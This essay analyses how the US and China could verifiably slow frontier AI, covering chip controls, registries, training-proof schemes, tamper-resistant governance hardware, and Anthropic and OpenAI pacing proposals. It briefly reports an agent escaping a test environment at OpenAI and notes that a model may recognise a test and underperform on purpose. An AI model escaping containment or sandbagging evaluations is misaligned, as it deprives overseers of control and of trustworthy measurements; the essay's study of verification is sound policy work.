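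Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in overseas data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times say that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Cutting off access depends on data centres finding out who their customers really are, which is harder than checking physical shipments.

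The control will weaken if China can make advanced chips without ASML. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the necessary machine, which produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, already runs substantial live traffic for one of its models on Huawei's chips, according to TechNode. Once China has its own supply, Washington will need Beijing's consent to impose any limit there.

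Open-weight models shorten the delay that a limit can create. Raschka estimates that the best one trails the leaders by about three months, but this estimate compares only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes charts in which Anthropic revealed three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The real lag is therefore longer than three months, which gives defenders more time if the laboratories warn them. A rule that applies only at release would also not cover the most capable models, which their developers may already be using for AI research.

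It is also hard to decide where to set the limit. According to the same report, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far less. Some were the most capable models in the world at the time. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning, so it may not cover some of the models it was presumably written for. A lower limit would cover many harmless models, and regulators would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved.

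If AI can improve those algorithms by itself, freezing the supply of chips might not stop progress. Tom's Hardware describes a disagreement between Tom Davidson of Forethought and Epoch AI. Davidson thinks a shortage of compute might slow such a process only in its late stages. Epoch AI counters that research needs experiments as well as ideas. If more thinking can't replace experiments, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would soon be waiting to run them. Limits on compute are much more valuable if Epoch AI is right.

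### Training spread across many sites

Chips that train a model together normally exchange results after every step, so developers put them in one place with very fast connections. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that needs far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes.

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters of two bytes each, so each exchange of results involves 20 gigabytes. This takes 160 seconds over an internet link of one gigabit a second. If a training step takes 20 seconds, exchanging results after every step makes the run take nine times as long. Exchanging them every 500 steps adds less than 2% to the training time.

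In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model of that size, INTELLECT-1, on computers spread across three continents. This means inspectors can't rely on finding one enormous building. But the run took about 6 × 10²² calculations, some 1,700 times fewer than 10²⁶, so it doesn't show that anyone could train a frontier model this way.

Spreading a training run across many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, which helps a regulator who knows where the chips went. But it does make exemptions for small sites risky. Under a carelessly written rule, a thousand sites with 16 H100s each could all be exempt, even though together they would have 16,000 chips. The rule has to count all the chips that work together, whoever owns them and wherever they are.

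### Checks that rivals could use on each other

No single check covers everything that one developer would want to know about another.

| Check | What it shows | What rivals must still trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | The listed chips are where their owners reported them | Nobody has chips that are missing from the list | Governments could start now |
| Timed location signals | The chip's secret key is within a certain distance | Nobody has extracted the key from the chip | Early software exists |
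| Repeating parts of a training run | The declared code and data produced the declared model | The developer did no other training | Researchers have tested it on small models |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | A mathematical proof that the declared steps produced the model | The proof system is sound and the developer did no other training | Works for small networks only |
| Chips that require permission | The design blocks work that nobody has approved | The factory followed the design and nobody can tamper with the chip | Mostly on paper |

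A registry would give each chip an identity, and owners would report every sale and move. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare a random selection of chips with the list. The registry would be far from complete at first. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all as fast as an H100 and somebody could gather them, they could complete four runs of 10²⁶ calculations each, all at the same time, in under 90 days.

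Rapid growth in AI computing power makes it less of a problem to start a chip registry late. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that continues, a registry that lists only new chips will cover about half of all AI computing power within nine months and three quarters within eighteen. The unlisted chips also wear out and become outdated.

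Between visits, a chip can help to show where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the key is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This would expose a chip that had moved from Texas to Shanghai, but not one moved between neighbouring countries. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software for its newest chips. For a treaty, governments would need to make such software compulsory and persuade Huawei to offer something similar.

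### Proving which training run took place

A rival that knows where every chip is may still not know what the chips are doing. Jia and colleagues proposed a partial solution in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data, and a verifier repeats a few randomly chosen intervals and checks whether the results match the saved copies. If a developer has faked 50 of 1,000 intervals, a verifier who repeats 60 will find at least one fake about 95% of the time, using 6% of the original run's computation.

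Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches. Other researchers soon used that tolerance to forge training records with less computation than honest training requires. In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh found a way to make several types of Nvidia chip produce identical results when training small models, which would remove the need for tolerance.

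The verifier in these schemes sees the model and the data, which no company wants to show a competitor. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system, Kaizen, in 2024. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters, producing the proof took 15 minutes for each training step, and checking it took 0.13 seconds. A trillion-parameter model is 100,000 times larger and takes a great many steps to train, so the method is still far from practical for frontier models.

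Even a perfect proof about one training run doesn't show that the developer had no other runs. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model they are working on. An inspector then checks a random sample of chips to confirm that each fingerprint belongs to a declared run. If a tenth of the chips worked on a secret run, a sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The inspector has to trust that nobody has altered the recording software, and needs a complete registry of chips to sample from.

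The inspector could also compare the declared work with the total capacity. An owner of 10,000 H100s has 900,000 chip-days available in 90 days. If declared work accounts for 850,000, the remaining 50,000 are enough for a run of 1.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is over the limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. Breakdowns and idle time could easily explain a gap this small, which is less than 6% of capacity.

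Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, makes this accounting harder. The model practises tasks and learns from rewards, and much of the work is producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. A company could report such training as ordinary use unless the inspector can also check where the answers went.

### Chips that run only what is allowed

A chip that blocks forbidden work can prevent violations that inspection would only find afterwards. Tegmark and Omohundro call their chips that run only proof-carrying code "provably compliant hardware". A limit on compute is a far simpler rule than "cause no harm", and the chip can enforce it by counting.

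Kulp and colleagues at RAND described two simple mechanisms in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). The first licenses a chip for a set amount of computing, after which it stops until its owner obtains another licence. The second lets chips communicate quickly only within a small fixed group, which makes it hard to combine thousands of them into a large cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, goes further and proposes placing a second, openly documented processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor would monitor the chip and enforce rules that governments can update.

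Engineers could prove that the design of the small processor follows its rules, since it is much simpler than an AI model. People would still have to trust that the factory built that design. They would also have to trust the case to keep out the chip's owner, who has the strongest reason to break it open and can work on it undisturbed. Nvidia's H100 can already sign a statement about the software it is running, but in October 2025 researchers showed they could forge such statements with an attack called TEE.fail, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A treaty that relied on sealed chips would therefore still need inspectors to check the seals.

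Whoever issues the licences could also shut down every AI company in the world by refusing to renew them. Requiring signatures from both the US and Chinese governments would stop either from relaxing the rules alone, but it would also let either one shut down everyone's chips. Licences that last for months would prevent a dispute from causing an immediate shutdown, but they would also give a violator months to finish a training run. Separate companies could keep their models, staff and customers under this system, but they would depend on the signatories about as much as a licensed bank depends on its regulator.

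### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The essay argues that a slowdown by one country alone would not work. Anthropic made much the same argument in June in *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark.

They consider this urgent because AI increasingly does the work of building AI. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it faster. In May 2025 its model made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This suggests that experiments will get much quicker, but it doesn't show that AI can direct its own research, because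 this is one narrow task with a clear score.

Favaro and Clark wanted the option of an industry-wide pause, though Fortune (2026) described their report as urging one. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. A pause by Anthropic alone would only change which company was in front, so several laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions.

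Favaro and Clark thought a pause in AI development would be harder to check than nuclear arms control. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, chips have many ordinary uses, and a developer that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. They cited the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that verification is possible, but the trust and equipment behind such treaties took decades to build. They left open what should trigger a pause, what should end it and who should settle disputes, which are the questions on which a real agreement would be most likely to fail.

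In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that each frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from governments because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

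Anthropic adopted the first step without waiting for anyone else, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators could see unreleased models and notice a training run that the company had not declared, though this would not amount to mathematical proof. METR had much less access when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report from documents. Embedding evaluators also requires no new hardware, but it works only where a company lets them in, and China is unlikely to admit American ones.

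*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation in November that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", which seems to conflict with the June report's interest in a pause, though both favour slowing down. He also wants to keep export controls on chips while the United States seeks China's cooperation on safety. The controls preserve the American lead, which would let the United States slow down without falling behind. But they also strongly encourage China to build its own chip supply and give it little reason to let American inspectors count those chips.

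OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, published on 3 June 2026, proposes national rules based on state laws, a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a plan to prepare the government for AI-related threats. OpenAI calls the first proposal "reverse federalism" because Congress would adopt rules that California, New York and Illinois had already developed. CAISI, a federal agency, would lead the testing of the most advanced systems. OpenAI wants the requirements to be mandatory and to depend on a model's capabilities. It also wants shared measures of how close AI is to improving itself.

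This would tell the government a lot about what companies were building, but it falls well short of an agreed limit. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the plan would also override state laws on the same risks. He quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who likes the idea of a civilian agency doing mostly unclassified testing because it would keep the system from becoming a licensing regime. For someone who wants a body that can refuse permission, the lack of licensing is the plan's main defect.

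The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised the blueprint for explaining how it would override state laws in much more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that everything else depends on. Most of those do not exist yet. The White House Accord of September did not fill the gap, because its controls, audits and board oversight are voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

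### A limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The thresholds could rise as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman added that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. They argued that without shared rules, cautious laboratories fall behind.

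Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the next four words of a text. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4), or 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, which is 1.39 here. Lower is better for both.

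A limit on perplexity would catch algorithmic improvements that a limit on compute would miss. A developer that finds a more efficient algorithm can train a stronger model with the same chips, but the model's perplexity would fall. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure. Developers also watch the loss throughout pre-training, so they could stop a run when it reached the limit. For a fair comparison, all developers would need to measure perplexity on the same test text, which none of them had trained on.

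Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. He compared older OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability:

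| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. This is strong evidence against limiting models by loss alone.

He also thinks developers could easily cheat. They could change how they train a model so that its loss gets worse but the model doesn't get weaker, and they would give up almost nothing by doing so. An evaluator inside the company might notice the change but would have to show that it was meant to evade the limit.

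Kaplan's third objection is that companies would respond to a limit on pre-training by doing more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks models train on) and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) mentions Anthropic's further concern that laboratories could spend the wait finding better ways to train. Their models might then improve suddenly when the limit rose.

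These objections are reasons to measure more things, and Kaplan would keep loss while also tracking the ability of fully trained models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to game four measures than one, but the added measures are harder for outsiders to verify than loss. A model may recognise a test and do badly on purpose, and measuring a company's research speed requires records that only the company has.

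Cryptography could help verify a model's perplexity. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its model, receive a fresh test text, and prove that the model with that fingerprint produced the claimed score. In 2024, a system called zkLLM generated a proof of a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes without revealing the parameters. But such a proof covers only the model the developer submits. The developer could keep a better one on another server, so rivals would still need to account for its chips.

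Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check American companies fairly soon, since they could watch the loss during training and ask what the company's other chips were being used for. For Chinese companies, somebody would first have to negotiate access to the data centres.
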